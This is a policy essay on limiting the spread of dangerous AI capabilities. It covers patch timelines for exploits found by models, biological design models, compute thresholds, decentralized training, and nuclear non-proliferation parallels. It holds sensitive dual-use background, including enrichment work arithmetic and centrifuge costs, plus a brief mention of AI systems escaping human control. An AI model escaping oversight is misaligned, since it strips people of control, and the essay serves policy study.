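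Firefox and Chrome both send out updates weekly, which is fast by industry standards but still slower than 12 hours. Most other software is patched far more slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that flaws known to be under attack take a median of 87 days to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. But 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to Rapid7's data for the same quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

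### How long a delay would have to be

A delay is long enough for a given flaw if

W + L ≥ V + R + I

Here W is any warning that defenders get before the developer announces the model, and L is the lag until others can freely use a similar one. V is the time to find and verify the flaw, R is the time to write a repair, and I is the time until users install it.

For Mythos Preview, L was about 140 days, counting from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That is within the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for slightly older models. Anthropic put R at two weeks on average for serious flaws. If Moody's figure of 87 days is a fair guide to I, R and I together take 101 days, which leaves 39 days for V. Without advance warning, defenders therefore had to find and verify a flaw by about 16 May to have even odds of the repair being in place in time.

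Few of the open-source flaws met that deadline. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. The two-week average is probably also optimistic, because it only includes flaws already fixed, and the hard ones take longer. But Mozilla's deadline was in August, because a browser that updates itself has an I of days instead of months.

If Z.ai had held back, defenders would have had at most about three more months. In the eight weeks to 2 November, VulnCheck saw only 15 more flaws marked as fixed, while Claude models found almost 12,000 new candidate flaws. Even if the true number of repairs was several times higher, a backlog growing this much faster than people can work through it won't clear in three months, or even in a year. Hiring people to check reports and write repairs would have helped more than persuading one more developer to hold back.

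Other changes could reduce the right-hand side of the inequality. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, so attackers get no head start. Governments could also pay for repairs to the most important shared libraries. On the left-hand side, W is the easiest term to increase, because a developer usually knows what a model can do before announcing it, and trends in test results give some warning even before training ends. Power companies can start replacing old equipment without access to a new model.

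The inequality has to hold again for each new generation of models. Even if defenders had repaired every flaw Mythos Preview could find, they would still have faced an open model comparable to Mythos 5 in November. Toner concedes that her approach might fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits it to misuse by people, and doubts that gradual adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

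### Capabilities that favour the attacker

All this assumes that defenders can eventually repair what an attacker would exploit. That is easier than usual with software, because one repair protects every copy of a program once users install it, and a defender with a good model can find the same flaws as an attacker. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos "in some ways, easy to deal with" and think a few weeks may have been enough. That is plausible for browsers, but the record of the open-source projects suggests that even software, a relatively easy case, needed many months.

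Biology is the usual example of an offence-dominant capability. Human bodies can't be patched the way software can. Once a model has helped someone design a pathogen, defenders have to identify it, then develop, mass-produce and distribute a vaccine or treatment, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Vaccines, stockpiles and better buildings all take a long time to prepare, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience to pathogens nearly impossible.

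Suppose, purely for illustration, that after a biological capability spreads there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic attack. Over twenty years, the risk is 33.2 per cent. A five-month delay in which nobody can usefully prepare lowers it to 32.7 per cent. If preparations during those months cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the total falls to about 9 per cent. Almost all the value of the delay comes from the preparations, so if defences are impossible, only preventing the spread would help, and that would require near-universal compliance.

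A defence that takes five years to build can't be finished during a five-month lag, but governments can start on it before any dangerous model exists. Toner thinks the buffer has already opened for models that could help novices make known pathogens, and her suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and working on vaccines that protect against many viruses at once. Governments can do all of this without knowing which model will be dangerous or who will release it.

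Kapoor and Narayanan also reply that an attacker needs more than information. Someone with a design for a pathogen still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can guard these steps by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works just as well against an attacker who learned from a textbook. These measures are what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, and they make the lack of a good defence matter less.

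The strength of this reply depends partly on what the models can do. An AI tutor that can examine photographs of a failed experiment may make the need for practical skill less of a barrier, and the more it does so, the more safety depends on controlling materials and equipment. Those controls also need compliance, though from suppliers instead of AI developers, because an attacker refused by several suppliers can try another.

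## Dangerous models that need little compute or no large data centre

A compute threshold doesn't cover models below it, so a dangerous model could appear even if every developer complied. Specialised biological models are the main worry here, because they take far less compute than a leading chatbot. Training spread over many sites is a separate problem. Regulators rely on large data centres to enforce the threshold, and a distributed run may be well above it without needing one.

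### Biological models and the threshold of 10²³ FLOP

Biological AI models are trained on data about proteins, DNA or small molecules. ESM3, made by the American company EvolutionaryScale, was trained to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as a chatbot is trained to predict words, and can propose new ones. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, works in a similar way with DNA. Researchers use these models to look for drugs and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

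EvolutionaryScale put the training compute of the largest ESM3 model at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Evo 2.

Both models exceed the special threshold of 10²³ FLOP that the 2023 US executive order set for biological models. If the order had stayed in force, their developers would have had to report on cybersecurity and on tests for misuse, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. But these are among the largest biological models. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, known training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

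The table uses the same assumptions as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100 and a rent of $3 an hour.

| Training compute | Example | Time on 100 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | A mid-sized biological model, for illustration | 7 hours | $2,100 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Threshold in the revoked US order | 29 days | $210,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Evo 2 | 19 months | $4.2 million |
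| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold in California and New York | 79 years | $210 million |

A threshold low enough to cover the mid-sized model would apply to anyone who used a single H100 for a month. The EU's lowest threshold is also 10²³ FLOP, but it applies to general-purpose models, so a specialised protein model could fall outside it, whatever its size.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Epoch AI's survey concludes that the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, perhaps especially for abilities that matter to misuse. Epoch AI has found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), by NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built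 tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks.

### How open the tools are, and how dangerous

Most of these models come from universities, where publishing is the norm. In Epoch's survey, 23 per cent had open weights, 58 per cent had public code for running them and 46 per cent had public training data. Only 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were leading chatbots, which the survey included because they can answer questions about biology. Without the chatbots, the figure was 1.4 per cent. AI extracted the details for all but 72 of the models, though people checked every entry that reported safeguards.

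The survey includes about 275 models with public weights, from a little over a year of research. If a few of them were dangerous, a rule against publishing such models would need hundreds of research groups in many countries to agree to it, and most of those groups have never dealt with an AI regulator. About a fifth of the models in the survey are fine-tuned versions of an earlier one, so a single release can be the basis for many later projects.

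The American research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning the tools should be assessed case by case. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source.

A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to, and does not show that the tool has made an attack more likely. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards, as saying in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She worried more about open tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access. The experts NTI consulted described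 recent progress as refinement, and new tests found that large biological models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of AI adds more to the danger. The Belfer Center at Harvard thinks the most immediate risk is that chatbots and open tools lower the barriers for people with less skill. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that specialised tools could instead extend what experts can do and make deadlier attacks possible. Nobody has measured either effect well. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in Epoch's survey came with any test of whether they could do something harmful, so the lack of evidence of danger is only mildly reassuring.

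Controlling data may work better than controlling chips. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left some viral sequences out of the training data, which made both models worse at tasks involving viruses. Epoch points out that this protection is weak once the weights are public, because someone with suitable data can train the ability back in. The protection would last longer if the few laboratories that produce the most sensitive new data restricted access to it. This would require compliance from those laboratories rather than from everyone who owns a chip.

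### Why training normally needs fast links

The chips training a model must keep their copies of its weights identical. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average these changes, and all of them apply the result before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times a second.

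Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. The model took about 235,000 updates to train. Each update would involve sending 43 trillion bits (2 × 671 billion × 32), which takes eight days at a typical upload speed of 60 million bits a second.

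DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the groups communicate less often. Each group keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for H steps without contacting the others. The M groups then average how far their copies have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

Here θ_old stands for the weights every group started from and θₘ for the weights of group m after H steps. A second algorithm uses Δ to update the shared model, every group copies the new weights, and the cycle repeats. This cuts communication by a factor of H, and Douillard and colleagues could raise H to 500 with only a small loss in performance.

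The groups can also send less each time by transmitting only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. A 2026 run called Covenant-72B used an H of 30 and compressed each message 146-fold. Together these cut communication about 4,400-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years to a little over one.

Splitting training across eight groups instead of one lowers the model's quality as much as losing a third of the compute. Epoch calculates that, if this pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) finds that the groups' changes combine less well when the groups communicate less.

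*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that these methods interest both large companies that want to link several of their own data centres and communities that want to pool chips over the internet.

Google DeepMind (2026) has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits a second. It did so partly for reliability, because in the usual method one broken chip can stall all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated a run on 2.4 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. The chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time when they were all in one group, and 86 per cent of the time when they were split into 16 groups that didn't wait for each other.

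Splitting a training run across several data centres does little to weaken compute governance. Google's data centres are still large, and because Google owns them all, it can add up the compute across them. A rule that counts the total FLOP of a run would work as before, but a rule based on the size of a single site would not. Companies may not need to spread out much anyway. Epoch AI expects them to build sites of several gigawatts first (*Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*).

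### The largest runs over the internet

Community runs are harder to regulate, but so far they are small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one as of March 2026 and compares it with earlier models. The compute figures below use the same rule of thumb as for Evo 2. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

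| Model | Parameters | Training data | Compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 33% |
| Consilience (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 24% |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B (conventional) | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 66% |

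Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with somewhat less compute. About 20 participants trained it at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Doing this over ordinary internet connections was an achievement, but frontier models had improved a lot since 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Consilience used five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing on MMLU, although its developers had not finished training it when Lidin and colleagues ran the test.

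None of these runs comes near the thresholds for dangerous general-purpose models. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's stricter duties, and about a thousandth of what Epoch estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant training run without permission. The organisers scored each contribution, paid for the useful ones through a blockchain, and always kept slightly more participants than they needed so that they could replace any who left. A regulator would therefore gain little by persuading a few participants to drop out. It would do better to approach the organisers, who published their names with the model.

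Still, a large run of this kind needs many participants who refuse to comply at the same time. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes 7,900 H100s, or about a thousand participants with eight each. With a sixfold loss of efficiency, it would take six thousand participants. Assembling the compute is what Hirshleifer calls a total-effort task, so partial compliance helps the regulator here. If half the potential participants stay away, the run takes twice as long. This advantage disappears for small runs, because fifteen such participants could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a year even if they wasted a third of their compute. It also disappears once a run has finished and its organisers publish the weights, as those of Covenant-72B did, because people can then use the model no matter how many others refused to join.

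### How far internet training can grow

The compute used to train models over the internet grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, according to Epoch, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, training runs over the internet would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

They probably won't continue. Covenant-72B was less than twice the size of Consilience, and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which came out of the same network in August 2026, has only 10 billion parameters. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that the developer of Consilience has turned to training several models in parallel, with more emphasis on quality. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, someone should have completed a run of several times 10²⁴ FLOP by now, but no such run seems to have been announced.

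Epoch estimates how large a training run pooled computers could support by looking at other projects that pooled them. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

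The Bitcoin figure seems optimistic for AI. Bitcoin miners earn money directly from mining, but someone would have to pay the participants in a training run or give them a share of something valuable. At $3 an hour per H100, the Folding@home-scale run would cost about $42 million and the Bitcoin-scale run about $6 billion. An organisation with $6 billion could instead build a data centre, which would be more efficient. Epoch itself doubts that internet runs will reach the frontier this decade.

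But training runs over the internet don't have to reach the frontier to help dangerous capabilities spread. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, even after allowing for a threefold loss of efficiency, and better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same compute. Epoch concludes that internet training limits which models regulators can control through large data centres. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is safely above what internet training can reach for now. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP probably couldn't be enforced unless the rules also covered much smaller clusters, for example through the memory limits that Barnett mentions.

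### Compute spent after training

A training threshold also leaves out inference compute, the processing a model does when someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the first stage of training, including using more inference compute.

Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one succeeded. If each attempt by a model to write a working exploit has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99 per cent after 500. A hacker can check each exploit by running it. Someone who asks for 500 protein designs has to make and test them in a laboratory, so extra inference compute helps them less.

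Using a dangerous capability can take little compute. GLM-5.3 wrote exploits for Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 per release, which would rent one H100 for two weeks. No chip rule is likely to prevent use on that scale. But Barnett reasonably points out that if a dangerous capability needed a lot of inference compute, users would need a large cluster, which regulators could already be monitoring.

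The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect of inference scaling on governance depends on where developers spend the extra compute. If they spend it mostly when customers use the model, training thresholds become much less useful. Stolen or published weights also become much less useful, because whoever has them must still pay for the compute that makes the model capable. If developers spend the extra compute inside the company to train better models, the consequences are less clear.

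The second use has grown with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, which separate computers can do with little communication. INTELLECT-2, which Epoch describes as the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet as of 2025, used more than 800 machines and spent four times as much compute on attempts as on updating the model. A threshold that leaves out the attempts would miss most of the compute.

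### Thresholds as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that thresholds as lawmakers had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Her suggestions included thresholds that move over time and measures of risk that include more than compute.

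Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure and want to use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to test. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, is sceptical of relying on compute but accepts this use. Under EU law, a scientific panel can also flag a risky model below the threshold.

This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of such a model only has to do some tests and paperwork. It's a much weaker reply to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the threshold gives nobody a reason to test a model that falls below it. The EU panel helps only if its members already know about the model.

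*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU's upper threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly, since the largest training runs keep growing. That makes sense for what Toner calls a frontier target. For a fixed-capability target, the threshold has to go down as algorithms improve. A single threshold can't serve both targets, and current laws don't clearly specify which target they are meant to serve.

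### Which capabilities compute rules can reach

For any dangerous capability, let v be the risk that it spreads through models the rules cover and u the risk that it spreads through models they don't. If the two are independent, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

With v at 30 per cent and u at 15 per cent, the total is about 40 per cent. Perfect compliance would reduce v to zero but leave the total at 15 per cent, because compliance does not affect u, which depends on how much compute the capability needs and how the rules count that compute.

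| Capability | Can compute rules reach it? |
|---|---|
| New abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, while training them takes a large data centre |
| The same abilities a few years later | Less each year, and hardly at all once someone publishes the weights |
| Attacks that use many copies of a public model at once | Partly, through cloud companies and owners of large clusters |
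| A single attack with a public model | No |
| Specialised biological design tools | Only the few largest |

Compute rules can therefore restrict hacking capabilities at first but not later, and they could never restrict most specialised biological tools. But a biological attack may also depend on a general-purpose model that explains the methods to a novice or operates the specialised tools. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their chatbots in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Compute rules can delay the spread of the next such model, which might prevent some attacks by people who could not use the specialised tools alone. The rules would do little to stop experts who can already use those tools, so for that risk governments would have to rely on research groups that publish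 tools, laboratories that hold sensitive data, and companies that sell biological materials.

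## Nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals: two near-universal treaties

Compute rules are too new for anyone to know how many governments would accept a strict one, or what the rest would do. Two treaties have much longer records. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few states built nuclear weapons anyway, and some factories went on making a banned chemical, with very different consequences.

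### The falling cost of a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that sustains the explosion, and enrichment raises that share to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the used fuel.

These materials were the bottleneck from the start. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The uranium site at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford accounted for 84 per cent of that, compared with 4 per cent for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

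In 1963, US intelligence estimated that a country could build two plutonium bombs a year for $140 million to $180 million, plus $20 million to $30 million in yearly running costs (reproduced in National Security Archive, *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, 2005). The initial cost was less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project spent, even before adjusting for inflation, partly because the Americans had paid to try several methods at once and later builders knew which ones worked.

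Gas centrifuges then made enrichment cheaper. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, who estimated in 2014 that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that others would struggle to detect a secret plant.

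The first two premises of the argument for near-universal compliance therefore came true for nuclear weapons: the weapons became cheap, and many states could build them. But this took about seventy years, while the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell by a larger factor in seven years.

### Forecasts from 1963

Four states had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the warning to a secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973, and many others soon afterwards as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

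Of his eight countries, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built a nuclear weapon. China and Israel built them before 1973, and India and South Africa did later. At the start of 2026, nine states had a total of about 12,187 nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*.

A US intelligence estimate from June 1963 was less pessimistic than Kennedy. It found that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop an arsenal within ten years, but it predicted no widespread proliferation in that time. The analysts could not have been relying on the NPT, which did not exist yet. They had considered who wanted a bomb as well as who could build one. McNamara's table shows how much the two could differ, as it put Canada one or two years from a first test but rated its motivation "very low".

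The number of countries able to build nuclear weapons (N in the compliance formula) grew much as Kennedy feared, but most of them were very unlikely to build any. This is encouraging for AI only if developers with dangerous capabilities are similarly uninterested in spreading them, but several companies already publish model weights as part of their business.

### Who stayed outside and who cheated

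The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* counts 191 members, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Lawyers still dispute whether that withdrawal was valid. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as the states outside the treaty.

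If North Korea counts as having left, 190 of 195 states (97 per cent) belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All five states outside the treaty except South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

| Relation to the treaty | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Kept their weapons |
| Never joined | India, Israel, Pakistan | Built weapons |
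| Joined, then announced withdrawal | North Korea | Tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Joined after giving up its weapons | South Africa | Built six, then dismantled them |
| Pursued weapons in secret as members | Iraq, Libya, Syria | Did not succeed |

Iran belongs somewhere near the last row. It says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, says Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

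Membership of 97 per cent did not stop the states that most wanted a bomb, but the treaty system survived the four that acquired one outside it. A state that builds a bomb normally keeps it, so one builder is not always enough to spread the capability to everyone else. When India tested a bomb in 1974, it became one more holder of the weapon and a danger to Pakistan, but it did not put a bomb within reach of every other government.

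### Safeguards, supplier controls, guarantees and force

Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. According to NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, such verification depends on whether inspectors can detect a significant violation, whether they detect it in time, and how other states respond.

Detection failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret programme that may have been less than a year from a first test. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. It now began to check whether they were complete, with no hidden sites left out. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, 133 countries have concluded an Additional Protocol that strengthens these checks. The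 agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

Supplier controls limit who can buy the equipment and materials. After India made its 1974 device in supposedly peaceful facilities, the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. These controls slow a state that depends on imports, but Kemp's findings suggest that they do much less to slow one willing to build simple centrifuges itself. A state that can manufacture its own AI chips would escape chip controls in the same way.

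Security guarantees make countries less likely to want nuclear weapons. In 1966, the US embassy in Bonn reported that West Germany would almost certainly not seek its own weapons unless something radical happened, such as a reversal of US security policy in Europe. American analysts thought Japan might reconsider its position on nuclear weapons if it lost confidence in US protection. Soviet allies had less choice. McNamara's table has "USSR prohibits" for East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, where other countries have an estimated number of years.

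Governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, potentially enough for ten bombs, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have been unable to since the strikes. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had told inspectors about and which they were due to visit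 on the day the bombing began.

Force thus delayed Iran's enrichment but also left outsiders knowing much less about it. The use of force may also have made treaty membership less attractive. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers wanted to quickly pass a bill to leave the treaty. In November, a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Iran was still a member at the time.

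### How much of this the treaty achieved

The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that states joined the NPT because they had little intention of building nuclear weapons anyway. If he is right, the treaty has had little effect despite its near-universal membership.

| Explanation for the small number of nuclear states | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and difficulty | Most early spending went on materials | Few states built weapons after centrifuges became easy to make |
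| Alliances | West Germany and Japan relied on US protection | Sweden and Switzerland also stopped, without a formal guarantee |
| The treaty | No state has built a weapon while under its safeguards | The keenest states stayed out or left |

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why few countries have built nuclear weapons in recent decades. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says he and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. No wave of new nuclear states followed. He thinks most capable countries preferred good economic and security relations to a bomb they didn't urgently need, and that the norm against nuclear weapons also played a part.

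Pressure from the two superpowers on their allies helps explain why states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty outlasted the Cold War. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

Statistical studies have not settled how the NPT affects proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with varying results. The effect is hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same states without the treaty, and the states that refused to join already differed from those that joined.

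The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably helped most with detection. Without its safeguards, Iraq or Libya could have pursued a bomb with no legal duty to admit inspectors, and other governments would have had less evidence for sanctions. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the former US official Robert Einhorn credits the treaty with export controls, monitoring and the threat of sanctions, as well as the norm against proliferation. It probably had little influence on states that never wanted a bomb. Its 97 per cent membership is therefore weak evidence that an equally broad AI treaty would work, unless that treaty's members had similar reasons to comply.

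The politics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are also getting worse. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. A dispute between the United States and Iran blocked the final document.

### A. Q. Khan and his customers

Pakistan is the closest parallel in this history to a developer who gives a capability away. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. He then built a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan wasn't a member of the NPT, so building a bomb didn't break the treaty. Its government exercised little control over Khan.

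Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's help slowed his three customers down. Khan had stolen a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or measurements. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to get its version working, whereas countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two years on average. If Montgomery is right, Khan's sales are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that a single holdout is enough.

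The sales also made the customers easier to detect, because they all needed the same unusual parts, which intelligence agencies knew to look for. American and British agencies knew about the shipments to Libya by 2000. In 2003, they had the German-owned ship *BBC China* intercepted on its way there, after tracking its cargo from the factory. Libya gave up its programme that year. Knowledge of the design also helped whoever sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

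Montgomery's case is convincing for Libya, which never came close to a bomb, but weaker for Iran. The comparison with a two-year programme assumes that Iran would have completed one without Khan, and despite the poor centrifuge design, Iran eventually built up the stockpile that inspectors can't now find. North Korea copied a better Pakistani centrifuge and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not give it the bomb, but he probably helped it build a larger arsenal.

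Khan's customers received drawings and second-hand parts but still had to build an industry, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights receives the finished product, including the know-how. A download also involves no shipment of telltale parts to intercept. Stolen algorithms would be more like Khan's blueprints, because the thief would still need chips, engineers and a good deal of practice.

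### Reactors in exchange for inspections

Nuclear technology has both valuable civilian uses and harmful ones, and the NPT handles this with a bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains that states without nuclear weapons agreed never to seek them, and in exchange the nuclear-weapon states agreed to help them acquire peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament. A government could have power stations as long as inspectors could see what happened to the fuel.

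Access to foreign nuclear suppliers gives some people inside each country a reason to support compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company that runs reactors would lose money if its government broke the rules and those suppliers cut it off. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu count this among the ways the treaty might work.

The difficulty is how much of the road to a bomb a civilian programme can cover. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units:

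work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making one kilogram at 90 per cent from natural uranium takes about 193 units. The table divides that work into steps, assuming the plant reuses the partly enriched leftovers.

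| Step | Work needed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 147 units | 76% |
| 4.5% to 60% | 43 units | 22% |
| 60% to 90% (weapons grade) | 3 units | 2% |

A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, and one with uranium enriched to 60 per cent has done almost all of it. The safest form of the bargain is to supply the fuel without the enrichment plant. Russia supplies fuel this way to Iran's power station at Bushehr, the only Iranian facility that inspectors have visited since the 2025 strikes.

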